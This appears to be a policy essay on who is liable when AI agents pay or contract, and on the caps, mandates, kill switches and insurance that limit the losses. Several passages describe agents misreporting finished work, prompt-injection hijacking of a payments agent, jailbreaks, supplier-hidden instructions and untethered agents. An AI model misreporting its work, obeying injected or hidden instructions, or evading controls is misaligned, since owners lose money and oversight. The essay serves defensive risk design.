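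Marino and Juels recommend kill switches for smart contracts, which the developer has to build in before release. An owner can insist on one in the contract that holds her money, but she has no such power over a contract her agent writes or money it earns at an address she doesn't know about.

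## Who is bound and who answers when an AI agent pays or signs?

An AI agent is not a legal person. It cannot own money, owe a debt or be sued, so a contract it makes binds somebody else or nobody. Under current law, the contract usually binds the deployer, even if the agent did something the deployer never wanted. The deployer then bears the loss unless a seller, a bank or the agent's maker has to share it.

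Air Canada tried to avoid this result in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that bereaved travelers could claim a discount after their trip. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, call the airline's argument predictable and warn against encouraging it, because companies could use it to limit their liability.

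The decision does not bind other courts, and it rested on a careless false statement rather than a contract. It is good evidence that a firm cannot deny responsibility for its software, but it does not settle when an agent's promise or order creates a contract.

### How an agent's act becomes the deployer's

Two American statutes deal with contracts made by software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. E-SIGN is a federal law from 2000. Both define an "electronic agent" broadly enough to cover any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, from a simple reordering script to a language model.

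Section 14 of UETA allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or agreed to. The wording comes from *Minnesota Statutes Sec. 325L.14* (2025), which also allows a contract between an electronic agent and a person. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

Section 14 establishes that a contract can exist, but not who is bound by it. Section 9 addresses that question by attributing an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. The other party can prove this in any way, for example by showing that a password system worked. UETA's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool and hold its user responsible for the results. They also anticipate autonomous programs, and leave it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

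E-SIGN likewise prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it. But this applies only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound, and E-SIGN does not define when it is.

In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a more detailed text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies (UNCITRAL, 2025, edition with commentary). Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take it. A court would identify this person from the circumstances, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action.

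A person cannot avoid having an AI agent's action attributed to them merely because the result was surprising. Attribution only identifies the person behind an action, and other law determines what that person owes. UNCITRAL's commentary starts from the principle that a business using an automated system in trade bears the risk of the system's output.

The small firm's owner would therefore normally be the user, even if she rents her agent from a software company. The model law leaves her free to sue that company under other law, but this may not help her much. Desai and Riedl expect companies that offer agents to disclaim perfect operation in their terms of service, as software companies already do.

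### Three orders that go wrong

Suppose the owner now lets her agent order supplies as well as pay for them, still with a $500 limit. Courts have decided few cases about AI agents, so the answers below are estimates based on the general rules.

| What happens | Is the firm bound? | Who bears the loss? | What could change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders $450 of ink for the wrong printer | Almost certainly | The firm | The seller knew of the mistake, or accepts returns |
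| The agent places an $1,800 order, and the seller cannot see the $500 limit | Probably | The firm | The seller had reason to know of the limit |
| A fraudster's email makes the agent order $480 of goods for delivery to him | Unsettled, but probably if the seller is innocent | The firm, or the seller if a court releases the firm | The seller had reason to be suspicious |

### The wrong goods

The ink seller received a clear order and filled it. Contract law seldom lets a buyer cancel because of her own mistake unless the seller knew or should have known about it. An order for four cartridges for the wrong printer looks like any other, but an order for four thousand from a firm with six employees might give the seller reason to suspect a mistake.

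Quoine v. B2C2 (2020) shows how hard it is to prove what a seller knew when the seller also uses software. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. After a fault cut the exchange off from outside market prices, B2C2's program sold ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The buyers had plainly not meant to pay such a price, but a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the contracts stood and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2. The majority ruled this way because the test was what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, and he had not known that buyers would trade at that price by mistake. One judge dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning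 of the trades.

The majority's approach in Quoine suits the programs in that case, which always gave the same output for the same input. It is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote down in advance what the model would offer. UNCITRAL considered a rule on whose state of mind counts when a system acts without human review, but left the question to judges. If a court followed Quoine, the owner would have to show that a person at the ink seller knew or suspected that buyers would order by mistake.

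Section 10 of UETA may let a person cancel an order if she mistypes a quantity on a website that offers no chance to correct it. The rule covers a person's error in dealing with somebody else's electronic agent but not an error by her own agent, so the agent's owner could be worse off than if she had ordered the ink herself.

### The limit the seller could not see

If a human bookkeeper had placed the $1,800 order, agency law would apply, which covers when one person (the agent) can act for another (the principal). An agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what she has said or done. This includes implied authority to take reasonable steps that she did not spell out. The bookkeeper knows about the $500 limit, so he has no actual authority to spend $1,800.

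The owner might still have to pay because of apparent authority. This exists when a seller reasonably believes the agent has authority, and that belief comes from something the principal, here the owner, said or did. For example, the owner may have given the bookkeeper the title of purchasing manager, or paid for earlier orders of this size. An instruction the seller never saw does not undo that impression.

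If there is no apparent authority either, the owner owes nothing, but the seller can usually claim against the bookkeeper for pretending to have authority. An AI agent has no money to pay such a claim, so if the law released the owner whenever her software exceeded a private limit, the seller could not recover the loss from anyone. The owner could also keep the bargains that turned out well and disown the rest.

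The model law leads to a similar result without a test of authority. The larger order would probably be attributed to the owner, because she deployed the agent, set its limits and let it deal with sellers, and an unexpected outcome does not prevent attribution. She could argue that she used the agent "for that purpose" only when it placed orders up to $500, but this argument is weak for the same reasons.

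UNCITRAL also offers countries an optional rule on unexpected actions, article 8. It stops the seller from relying on the order only if the owner could not reasonably have expected the order and the seller knew or should have known that she did not expect it. If the seller could not see the limit, the second condition will usually not be met, so the owner remains bound.

The first condition may also become harder to meet as test results accumulate. An owner whose agent broke its limit in 2% of trials could hardly claim that she could not reasonably have expected a violation. A test report showing no violations would help her on this point, but she would still have to show what the seller knew.

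Her bank's hard limit caps what the agent can spend, but not what it can promise. If the bank rejects the $1,800 transfer, the contract still exists and the seller can sue for the price. To cap the agent's promises, she needs a similar check on outgoing orders, or she must tell sellers about the limit. She could write into her supply contracts that orders above $500 are valid only with her signature, which would also be an agreed procedure under article 7.

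Standard terms for this purpose are still at an early stage. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) drafted some for the European Law Institute in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the institute had not approved them as of May 2026. In 2025 it adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts, though neither text is EU law.

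### The hijacked agent

A forged signature normally does not bind the person whose name was forged. If a fraudster uses prompt injection to make the agent order $480 of goods for delivery to his address, the owner can argue that the order was his act, not hers. The seller can reply that nobody forged anything, because the owner's own software sent the order from her account after reading an email she had set it to read. Section 9 of UETA does not clearly favor either argument.

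Article 8 of the model law covers interference by third parties as well as programming errors, under the same two conditions. A seller who had no reason to doubt the order could still rely on it, but a fraudster who poses as the seller could not, since he knows that the owner did not expect the order. The owner would then owe him nothing, but she would have to find him to get back any money the agent had already sent.

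The result is clearer when the fraudster diverts a payment. If the agent sends $480 to a false account, the firm still owes its real supplier, so it may pay twice. The owner is unlikely to recover the money from her bank. In the US, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most business transfers of this kind. If the firm and the bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally counts as the firm's own, even if nobody at the firm authorized it. An exception covers fraud that did not work through the customer's people or systems, but a hijacked agent is one of the customer's systems.

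The supplier may have to share the loss if its own carelessness helped the fraudster. In Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford (2018), hackers used a car dealer's email account to send a buyer false bank details. A US appeals court sent the case back so that the trial court could divide the loss according to how careless each firm had been. Under such a rule, the owner would be in a better position if her agent could pay only listed accounts and she confirmed every change by telephone.

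### Where agency law fits software badly

The law of agency also sets out what a human agent owes the principal. The agent must be loyal, which means putting her interests before his own. He must act with care, stay within his authority, pass on relevant information and keep her property separate from his. An agent who breaks these duties can lose his pay or have to compensate her, while one who keeps to them can claim back his expenses.

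These rules assume a person who agreed to the relationship and wants to avoid penalties. Software does neither, so the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a program as its user's instrument, not as an agent. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law to identify and describe problems with AI agents, such as hidden information. Desai and Riedl also use it this way but look mainly to software design for solutions.

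It can also be unclear who the principal is. The paper *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosting companies, application developers and users all shape an agent's behavior, but agency law assumes a two-party relationship. It also argues that AI agents cannot fulfill the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience.

Desai and Riedl illustrate the loyalty problem with an example. A user asks an agent to buy a record player for under $450. The agent buys one for $350 because its maker earns a commission from that shop, although another shop sells the same model for $300. The agent has completed the task within budget, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

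An instruction hierarchy can make such conduct more likely because it ranks the company that deploys a model above the user. Desai and Riedl cite an example from OpenAI's published rules of February 2025, in which a store's assistant correctly declines to sell a competitor's product. They conclude that such an assistant would legally represent the store, not the customer.

The owner of the payments agent could face the same conflict if her software supplier secretly instructed the agent to prefer certain sellers. The agent would still pass a test of the $500 limit and could resist every prompt injection, because the supplier is a source it has learned to obey. Desai and Riedl propose training models to be loyal and to disclose when they are acting for a user, in addition to the usual goals of being helpful, honest and harmless. This would help only if the training worked reliably, which the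 owner would struggle to check.

### Can software discipline an agent better than the law disciplines a person?

Desai and Riedl argue that software can make it impossible for an AI agent to break some of its limits. The law sets limits for a human agent and punishes him for breaking them, but he can still break them. Their argument relies mainly on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed formats in which one program sends requests to another. To buy a book, an agent must send the shop's API the product, the address and valid payment details. The shop then asks the card company to approve the payment, and either company can refuse.

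They illustrate this with a historian who asks her agent to find books on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have driven one book up to $24 million. The agent tries to buy it, but the card company declines the purchase because the price exceeds her credit limit. She could also set an alert for large purchases or dispute a charge afterward. Shops can refuse to deal with an agent whose orders lead to too many returns.

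The argument is convincing for limits that a program outside the model can check, such as an amount or a list of permitted payees. A bookkeeper who knows the firm's passwords can ignore a $500 limit, but a payments agent cannot override one that the bank enforces. Software can also give the seller better information than a human agent might. For example, it could attach the spending limit to each order, which would let the seller see the limit.

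The argument is less convincing for ordinary losses. A credit limit would block the purchase of a $24 million book, but not a second $480 payment on the same invoice. Desai and Riedl themselves mention a reporter whose OpenAI agent bought a dozen eggs without asking him first, for $31.43 including delivery, a charge the card company had no reason to refuse. A credit card charge is also easier to dispute than a bank transfer.

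The protection also depends on which tools the agent has. An agent that operates a web browser or types commands into a computer can do much of what a person could do. Desai and Riedl concede that this removes some of the barriers, but reply that such an agent must still log in and pay like anyone else. That requirement stops a stranger's agent, but it doesn't stop the owner's, because she has given it the passwords it needs.

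Their second safeguard is training, which they describe as a strong barrier to misuse. FAR.AI's cheap jailbreaks of two leading models make this look too optimistic. They also argue that software has little room to disobey a requirement to report the information it has. That is true of a log that ordinary software keeps, but not of a model's own account, since agents have reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

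Software design therefore controls an agent better than the law controls a person if someone has installed the right check, but without that check the law must still determine who pays.

### What the Financial Conduct Authority expects

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* on November 24, 2026. The document addresses financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

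Whether a company needs the FCA's authorization for its AI agent depends on what the agent does. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) explains that the company may need it once the agent goes beyond giving information and starts transactions, moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions. Calling itself a technology provider doesn't exempt the company. Some products will need authorization at launch, and others may need it later as their functions expand.

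*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require authorization. These are services to others, so a British owner whose agent pays only her own firm's bills would probably not need authorization. The company that sells her the agent might need it if its product starts payments from customers' bank accounts.

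Authorized firms remain responsible for following the rules whether they build an AI system or buy it, and their senior managers answer for its use. Otherwise a bank could avoid its duties by buying software from a company the FCA does not supervise. According to Albu, firms must show that they understand how autonomous a system is, what risks it creates and which controls can manage those risks in real time, including under stress. They must also meet the UK's Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers.

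The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who send their own agents. A firm should work out how to recognize an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders, and what liability it would take on by doing so. These questions matter for the invisible limit, because a bank that asks what the agent may do and learns about the $500 limit can no longer say that it did not know.

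The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October and updated on December 1, gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision of firms, its contact with the industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test their systems. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the regulator thinks agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

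In October, the FCA joined the UK's three other digital regulators in a statement on personal AI agents. It also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers, but has not set a date. These steps do not yet amount to a separate set of British rules for agentic finance.

### Responsibility without a standard of control

The expectations that Albu describes require firms to understand and manage their agents, but set no maximum violation rate or time limit for an agent to stop. UNCITRAL's model law does not require human oversight and leaves rules on the design and operation of automated systems to other laws.

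The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk. It will require makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. In finance, the high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. An agent that pays a firm's suppliers is not high-risk merely because it handles money. Even for high-risk systems, the Act does not state how often a stop command must work.

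The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects, but it would not cover the owner's loss. Only individuals can claim under it, and they cannot claim for purely financial losses. A firm that loses $480 would have to rely on its contract with the software company or on national law.

Making the deployer pay for losses gives her a reason to choose a controllable agent and limit what it can do. This works reasonably well for a bank, which can test its systems and negotiate with suppliers. The owner of a small firm can set limits at her bank, but she cannot retrain the model or run thousands of trials. The company that could do both may have excluded most of its liability in its terms of service. Current law often places the loss on the person least able to find out how reliably the agent can be controlled.

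## What controllability should be required of agents with money or contracts?

An agent that can spend money should have limits that hold even if the model fails completely, and somebody should set aside enough money to cover the largest loss those limits allow. Test scores can help determine the price of that cover and how much human approval the agent needs, but they can't replace the limits. Contracts need separate limits, because one signature can create a debt far larger than the agent's payment cap.

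### Four approaches

A regulator could require a model to pass a test before it handles payments, such as by keeping its violation rate below 0.1%. A developer can run thousands of trials once for all its customers, which a small firm could not afford to do itself. A good test can also cover harms that a payment cap doesn't limit, such as leaking suppliers' bank details. But a passing score is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who adapts. If the attacker found a message that always worked, sending it repeatedly would raise the violation rate from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

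Hard limits avoid this problem because they don't depend on the model. If the bank rejects every transfer above $500, the owner of the payments agent can confirm that the limit works by submitting a transfer for $501. However, software can enforce limits only on what it can measure, such as an amount, and a limit tight enough to prevent every mistake would also prevent the agent from doing any work.

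Financial backing means setting money aside for losses, through escrow, collateral, capital or insurance. It can compensate the victim regardless of what caused the loss, and it gives whoever put up the money a reason to make the agent safer. It is hard to decide how much to set aside, because nobody has a long record of agents' losses. Money also can't reverse some harms, such as the leak of a customer's medical records.

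Lawmakers could also keep existing liability law, under which the deployer usually pays. This leaves precautions to the deployer, who knows the business best. Its main weakness is the judgment-proof problem. Liability deters only up to the value of the assets a court can seize, as the economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson explain in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (2026). A firm worth $20,000 has no more to lose from a claim for $2 million than from one for $20,000.

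### What a cap limits and a test score cannot

Suppose that 3,000 clean trials have put an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate at which the agent makes bad payments of any kind. It makes 20 payments a day, and the bank rejects anything above $500. The expected loss is then at most:

20 payments × $500 × 0.1% = $10 a day

If a fraudster takes over the agent, the 0.1% no longer applies. Every payment could be bad, so the firm could lose $10,000 a day (20 × $500). Most of the firm's invoices are well below $500, so the owner can set a daily cap of $5,000 without holding up much work. If she takes two days to notice the fraud, the firm could lose $10,000 with the cap and $20,000 without it.

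| Model and limits | Expected loss per day from ordinary failures | Most a hijacked agent could lose in two days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% violation rate, no limits outside the model | Depends on the size of the bad payments | Everything in the account |
| 0.1% violation rate, 20 payments of up to $500 | Up to $10 | $20,000 |
| 0.01% violation rate, 20 payments of up to $500 | Up to $1 | $20,000 |
| 0.1% violation rate, daily cap of $5,000 added | Up to $10 | $10,000 |

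A model with a tenth of the violation rate reduces the ordinary losses but doesn't change what a hijacker could take. Only the caps and the time to detection do that:

Largest loss = daily cap × days until somebody notices

Noticing fraud sooner therefore protects the owner as much as lowering the cap does. If she read her bank statement every evening, she could lose at most $5,000. Delaying settlement has a similar effect. If the bank holds each payment for a day and she notices the fraud at the end of the second day, she can still cancel the second day's payments.

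This bound assumes that the agent has no other way to spend, such as a company credit card.

### Controls on a payment

Each of the controls below has a gap, so the owner needs several of them.

| Control | What it does | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each payment | The bank rejects anything above $500 | An $800 invoice that the agent splits in two |
| Daily cap | The bank rejects payments once the day's total reaches $5,000 | Small losses that build up over weeks |
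| Approved payees | Money can go only to accounts on the owner's list | A false invoice from a listed supplier |
| Signed mandate | The payee can check what the owner authorized | A bad payment that fits the authorization |
| Human approval | The owner confirms larger payments in the bank's app | Anything she approves without reading |
| Delayed settlement | The bank holds a payment for a day so that she can cancel it | Fraud that nobody notices within the day |
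| Revocable key | The agent has its own login, which she can cancel without losing hers | Payments the agent sent before she canceled it |
| Log | The bank records every payment where the agent can't edit the record | Anything that nobody checks |
| Tested halt | One command stops the agent and cancels its scheduled payments | Payments that have already settled |

These controls can satisfy the five requirements that Li and colleagues set for a controllable system. They also want regulators to demand evidence that a high-risk system stays governable when it departs from what people intend. The owner can collect some of that evidence herself:

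- **Authority:** She sends the agent an invoice for $1,800 that claims she has already approved it. The payment should wait for her confirmation.
- **Interruptibility:** She cancels the agent's key halfway through a run and counts the payments that still go out, including any through other tools.
- **Runtime enforceability:** She submits a payment of $501 herself. The bank should reject it whatever the model does.
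- **Persistence:** She repeats these checks a month later, and again after every update to the model.
- **Auditability:** She compares the agent's log with the bank's records and looks for payments that appear in only one of them.

### One invoice from authorization to receipt

A signed mandate is the least familiar of these controls. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for such mandates. Its mandates are cryptographically signed digital documents, so any later change is detectable. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, links a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent is buying, to a Payment Mandate, which covers the payment. According to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, each mandate has an open and a closed form, so an owner who won't be present can sign her rules in advance and the agent can complete the details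 of each purchase later.

Suppose a supplier on the owner's list charges $480 for printer paper. AP2's initial version supports cards, with bank transfers planned for later, so the agent pays by card. In simplified form, the payment works like this:

1. The owner signs an open mandate that lets the agent buy office supplies from listed suppliers for up to $500 per order until the end of the month. She signs with her own key, which the agent cannot use.
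2. The agent matches the supplier's total to an order and completes a Checkout Mandate for the paper at $480.
3. It completes a linked Payment Mandate for the same amount.
4. The supplier checks the signatures and whether the order fits the owner's rules. The card company makes its own checks and applies the daily cap.
5. The card network moves the money. AP2 doesn't do this itself, as Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* points out. It only proves that somebody approved the payment.
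6. The agent receives a receipt for the order and another for the payment. The owner can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

An $1,800 order would fall outside the mandate, so the agent would have to ask the owner for a new signature. A payment to a fraudster would fail because he is not on the list. But if the agent paid the same $480 invoice twice, both payments could fit the owner's rules, so the card company would also need to check for duplicates. A hijacked agent could also keep completing valid mandates until it reached the daily cap.

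A small firm can't yet rely on its suppliers to check mandates. Lumar's *AP2* described adoption as still in early pilots in July 2026. The card industry is working on the same problem. Its technical standards body, EMVCo, is developing a way for merchants, card issuers and networks to find out what a consumer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that card networks are also using payments between businesses to set rules for agents.

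### What the rules for automated trading require

Software has placed orders on stock exchanges for decades, and regulators already require limits outside the trading program. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers direct access to one (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

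The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires these firms to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates and orders whose price or size is out of bounds, either individually or over a short period. Similar checks on payments would catch an invoice that is paid twice or split in two, which a $500 cap misses. The broker must directly and exclusively manage the financial controls, so a customer can't relax them. Its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

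The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called RTS 6, requires an investment firm to test a trading algorithm before using it and to set limits in advance on the price, value and number of its orders. The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately ("kill functionality") and must know which algorithm sent each order. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm remains fully responsible for software it buys from others.

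RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes, says that regulators expect firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments. The note describes a non-binding briefing from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026).

A written rule is not enough without controls that enforce it. According to the SEC (2013), a faulty software update at the broker Knight Capital on August 1, 2012, made its system send more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. The market access rule was already in force, but Knight had not linked the account receiving the trades to its automated limits on total exposure. It also lacked a control at the last point before orders left the firm, such as a comparison of outgoing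 orders with those customers had placed. The owner of the payments agent should likewise have her bank enforce the cap, so that the check comes after any software that could go wrong.

Most of these rules would suit payments, but four differences matter:

- **Reversibility:** A kill function cancels orders that nobody has executed yet, whereas many payments settle within seconds. Knight also received shares for its money, so it lost only part of the several billion dollars it spent. A payment to a fraudster loses the full amount, which makes delayed settlement more important for payments than for trades.
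- **Checkable terms:** A trading order consists of a few standard fields, such as a price and a quantity. Software can check these easily, but it can't reliably check whether a supplier delivered the goods on an invoice.
- **Outside instructions:** A conventional trading program responds to market data and doesn't follow instructions in text that strangers send it. Tests before use are therefore better evidence for such a program than for a language model.
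- **Staff and incentives:** Trading firms employ people to manage risk, while the small firm has only its owner. RTS 6 suggests a solution, because a firm that gives clients direct access to a market must apply its own controls to their orders, and only that firm may change the limits. A bank could do the same for customers who use agents. But a broker has a stake in its clients' trades, while a bank usually doesn't bear the loss when a customer's agent misdirects a payment. Banks may therefore offer such controls only if a rule requires them to.

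### Escrow, collateral and insurance

Caps limit a loss but don't compensate the user for it. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for payments to and through agents. It has separate rules for the agent's fee and the money the agent handles. A third party holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job. If the agent needs the user's money before anyone can check its work, an underwriter can promise to repay losses for a premium. The underwriter may also require the agent's provider to post collateral, which the provider can lose if the agent fails.

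In the paper's example, Andy's assistant agent hires another agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The $2 fee goes into escrow, the premium is $0.20, and the provider posts $1 as collateral. If the hired agent loses the entire $10 and the policy covers all of it, the underwriter repays $10, keeps the $1 and loses $9. The premium covers the expected loss only if the agent fails less than about 2.2% of the time (0.20 ÷ 9).

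Because an assistant is acting for Andy, releasing the $10 requires approval from both the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter. The underwriter can take over routine approvals from the user, which is reasonable as long as the underwriter pays for its mistakes. A user who declines the cover must sign a statement accepting the full risk.

Hua and colleagues leave others to estimate how much risk an agent poses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports that they see accurate pricing as the main obstacle. Two of the seven work for t54.ai, the startup that publishes the standard's code, so those two have a commercial interest in the standard's adoption. The protection also depends on an evaluator who judges failures fairly and an underwriter who can pay.

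The caps limit the payments agent's largest loss before detection to $10,000, so the company that supplies the agent should post that much as collateral or buy insurance for it. The test result helps set the premium. An expected loss of up to $10 a day is up to $3,650 a year. If the company ran 30,000 clean trials instead of 3,000, the upper bound would fall to 0.01% and the expected loss to at most $365 a year. The premium would also have to cover the risk of a hijacking.

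An insurer would normally need to hold far less than $10,000 per customer, because few customers have a loss at the same time. Simultaneous losses are more likely with agents, since many firms may use the same model and one attack can work on all of them. If an attack succeeded at 85 of 1,000 insured firms, the claims could reach $850,000 within two days. An insurer should therefore hold enough to pay the claims from a successful attack on the most common model it covers.

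### Agents without an owner

Collateral works best when somebody is responsible for the agent. Cowen and Pearson consider "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can trace to a person or company that a court could hold responsible. An agent can become untethered if its owner dies or if its formal owner is a shell company with no assets. The issue has become more urgent because Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed letting AI agents run their own companies, as Broughel notes in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*.

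Cowen and Pearson ask whether agents with money or contracts should have to hold capital of their own. They present this as an exploratory test, not a recommendation. The threat of losing capital would deter an agent only if it had a lasting identity, valued money and kept its assets where a court could seize them. An agent could escape the threat by abandoning its registered identity or by paying a person to open an account for it. Capital requirements also act like a tax, so setting them too high would push agents toward less regulated places. Cowen and Pearson conclude that holding capital might make a mostly law-abiding agent more careful but would probably not stop a malicious one.

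Capital could still compensate victims, as long as the money exists and a court can reach it. But the amount needed is hard to estimate. The $10,000 for the payments agent is based on the owner noticing a problem within two days. An untethered agent has no owner to notice, so the losses it causes could grow until a victim or a bank intervened.

Banks and card networks may be in a better position to act. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton argues that payment systems are a natural place to control agents because a few large institutions handle most payments and already monitor and block transactions to prevent money laundering. Denton suggests that regulators could require owners to register wallets that agents control, cap the value or number of their payments, restrict what they can buy, and flag unusual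 activity for review. In an emergency, an authority could cut agents off from the payment system. Regulators could relax these controls later if fears about agents proved exaggerated. The post gives Denton's views, not the Bank's.

Agents could use cryptocurrency to avoid these controls, but Denton replies that most economic activity still depends on regulated finance and that exchanges remain a point of control. This is a good answer for agents that need to buy from ordinary businesses. Recognizing agents is a harder problem, because an agent that logs in with its owner's password looks like the owner. The proposal would therefore work best for people willing to register their agents, and more people are likely to register if registered agents get services such as higher caps or cheaper insurance.

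Cutting off payments also doesn't stop an agent from making promises.

### Limits on contracts

Suppose the agent signs a three-year lease on a copier for $400 a month. Each payment is below the $500 cap, but the firm has taken on a debt of $14,400. A hijacked agent that signed 20 such leases in a day would commit the firm to $288,000 before the bank processed any payments. The firm would probably have to honor leases with sellers who had no reason to suspect a problem.

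Financial regulation offers a precedent here too. The Code of Federal Regulations contains a 1998 rule for dealers in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The managers of these firms must have procedures that authorize specific employees to make particular types of transactions, set any limits on the amounts and provide for oversight. A firm can give its agent the same kind of restricted authority:

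- **Type:** The agent may place orders for listed goods on the firm's standard form. It may not sign leases, loans, guarantees or promises to cover somebody else's losses, because the cost of some of these has no upper limit.
- **Length:** No contract may last longer than 30 days or renew automatically.
- **Total commitment:** Everything the firm has agreed to buy but not yet paid for, including cancellation fees, may not exceed $5,000.
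- **Notice:** Every supplier receives a statement that larger or longer contracts are valid only with the owner's signature.

The limit on total commitment is the equivalent of the daily cap. When the firm pays for an order, that amount no longer counts toward the limit, and the agent can order again. Under this limit, a hijacked agent could pay out $10,000 in two days and leave the firm with $5,000 in new debts, which raises the amount at risk to $15,000.

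These limits are harder to enforce than a payment cap because no bank stands between the agent and the seller. The firm can keep its signing key in a separate program that accepts only the standard form and adds up the commitments. But an agent with an email account might still make a binding promise in an ordinary message, without the key. Notifying sellers is the best protection, but it won't help with a seller who never received the notice, so the agent should be able to email only suppliers on the list.

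### Routine approvals, rigid limits and the cost to small firms

People who approve many payments tend to stop reading them. Before the market opened on the morning of Knight's losses, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, and nobody acted on them. A warning has to stand out and require a decision, and these emails were not designed as alerts.

The best remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. If each check takes two minutes, approving all 20 payments would take the owner 40 minutes a day. If she only has to approve payments over $500, and there are two of those a day, she needs four minutes and is more likely to read them carefully. She can measure her attention by having somebody add ten false invoices over a few months. If she approves five of them, she should expect her reviews to stop only about half of the bad payments that reach her.

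Rigid limits can also remove the benefit of using an agent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed control system may block too much or require unnecessary human intervention, but they argue that these drawbacks are acceptable when a loss of control would do more damage. That is true of large or irreversible payments, but it doesn't justify making the owner confirm a $12 order for pens.

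RTS 6 shows how to allow exceptions safely. A firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after risk management staff have verified it and a designated person has authorized it. The owner could similarly approve a single payment of $1,800 without raising the $500 cap. She should be cautious about raising the cap just because the agent has performed well for months. A good record is little evidence of what a hijacker could do, so the cap should depend on how much the firm can afford to lose.

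The most serious objection is the cost to small firms. If the owner had to commission 30,000 trials and lock up $15,000 herself, she might do better to hire a part-time bookkeeper. A bank or a large software company can spread the cost of tests and controls over many customers, so the law should place each duty on whoever can perform it most cheaply. The bank can provide caps, payee lists and delayed settlement, and the software company can pay for the tests and the insurance. Both will pass on some of the cost in their prices, but each firm will pay far less for a shared test than for its own.

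### Requirements by amount, reversibility and tested controllability

The requirements in this table combine the trading rules and proposals described above. No regulator has adopted them, and the dollar amounts are judgments for a small firm. The amount at risk is the most a hijacked agent could lose, including new debts, before somebody notices. Each row includes the requirements of the rows above it.

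| Amount at risk | Basic requirements | Added if the money is hard to recover | Role of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | Caps per payment and per day, limits on contracts, a revocable key, and a log that the agent can't edit | Approved payees only | No test required |
| $1,000 to $20,000 | Approved payees, human approval above a threshold, a halt that the owner tests regularly, and collateral or insurance equal to the amount at risk | A one-day delay before settlement | Without a current test report, the owner approves every payment |
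| Above $20,000 | Real-time alerts, and a named person who certifies the controls every year | Human approval of every payment and contract | The report must cover attackers who adapt to the agent's defenses |

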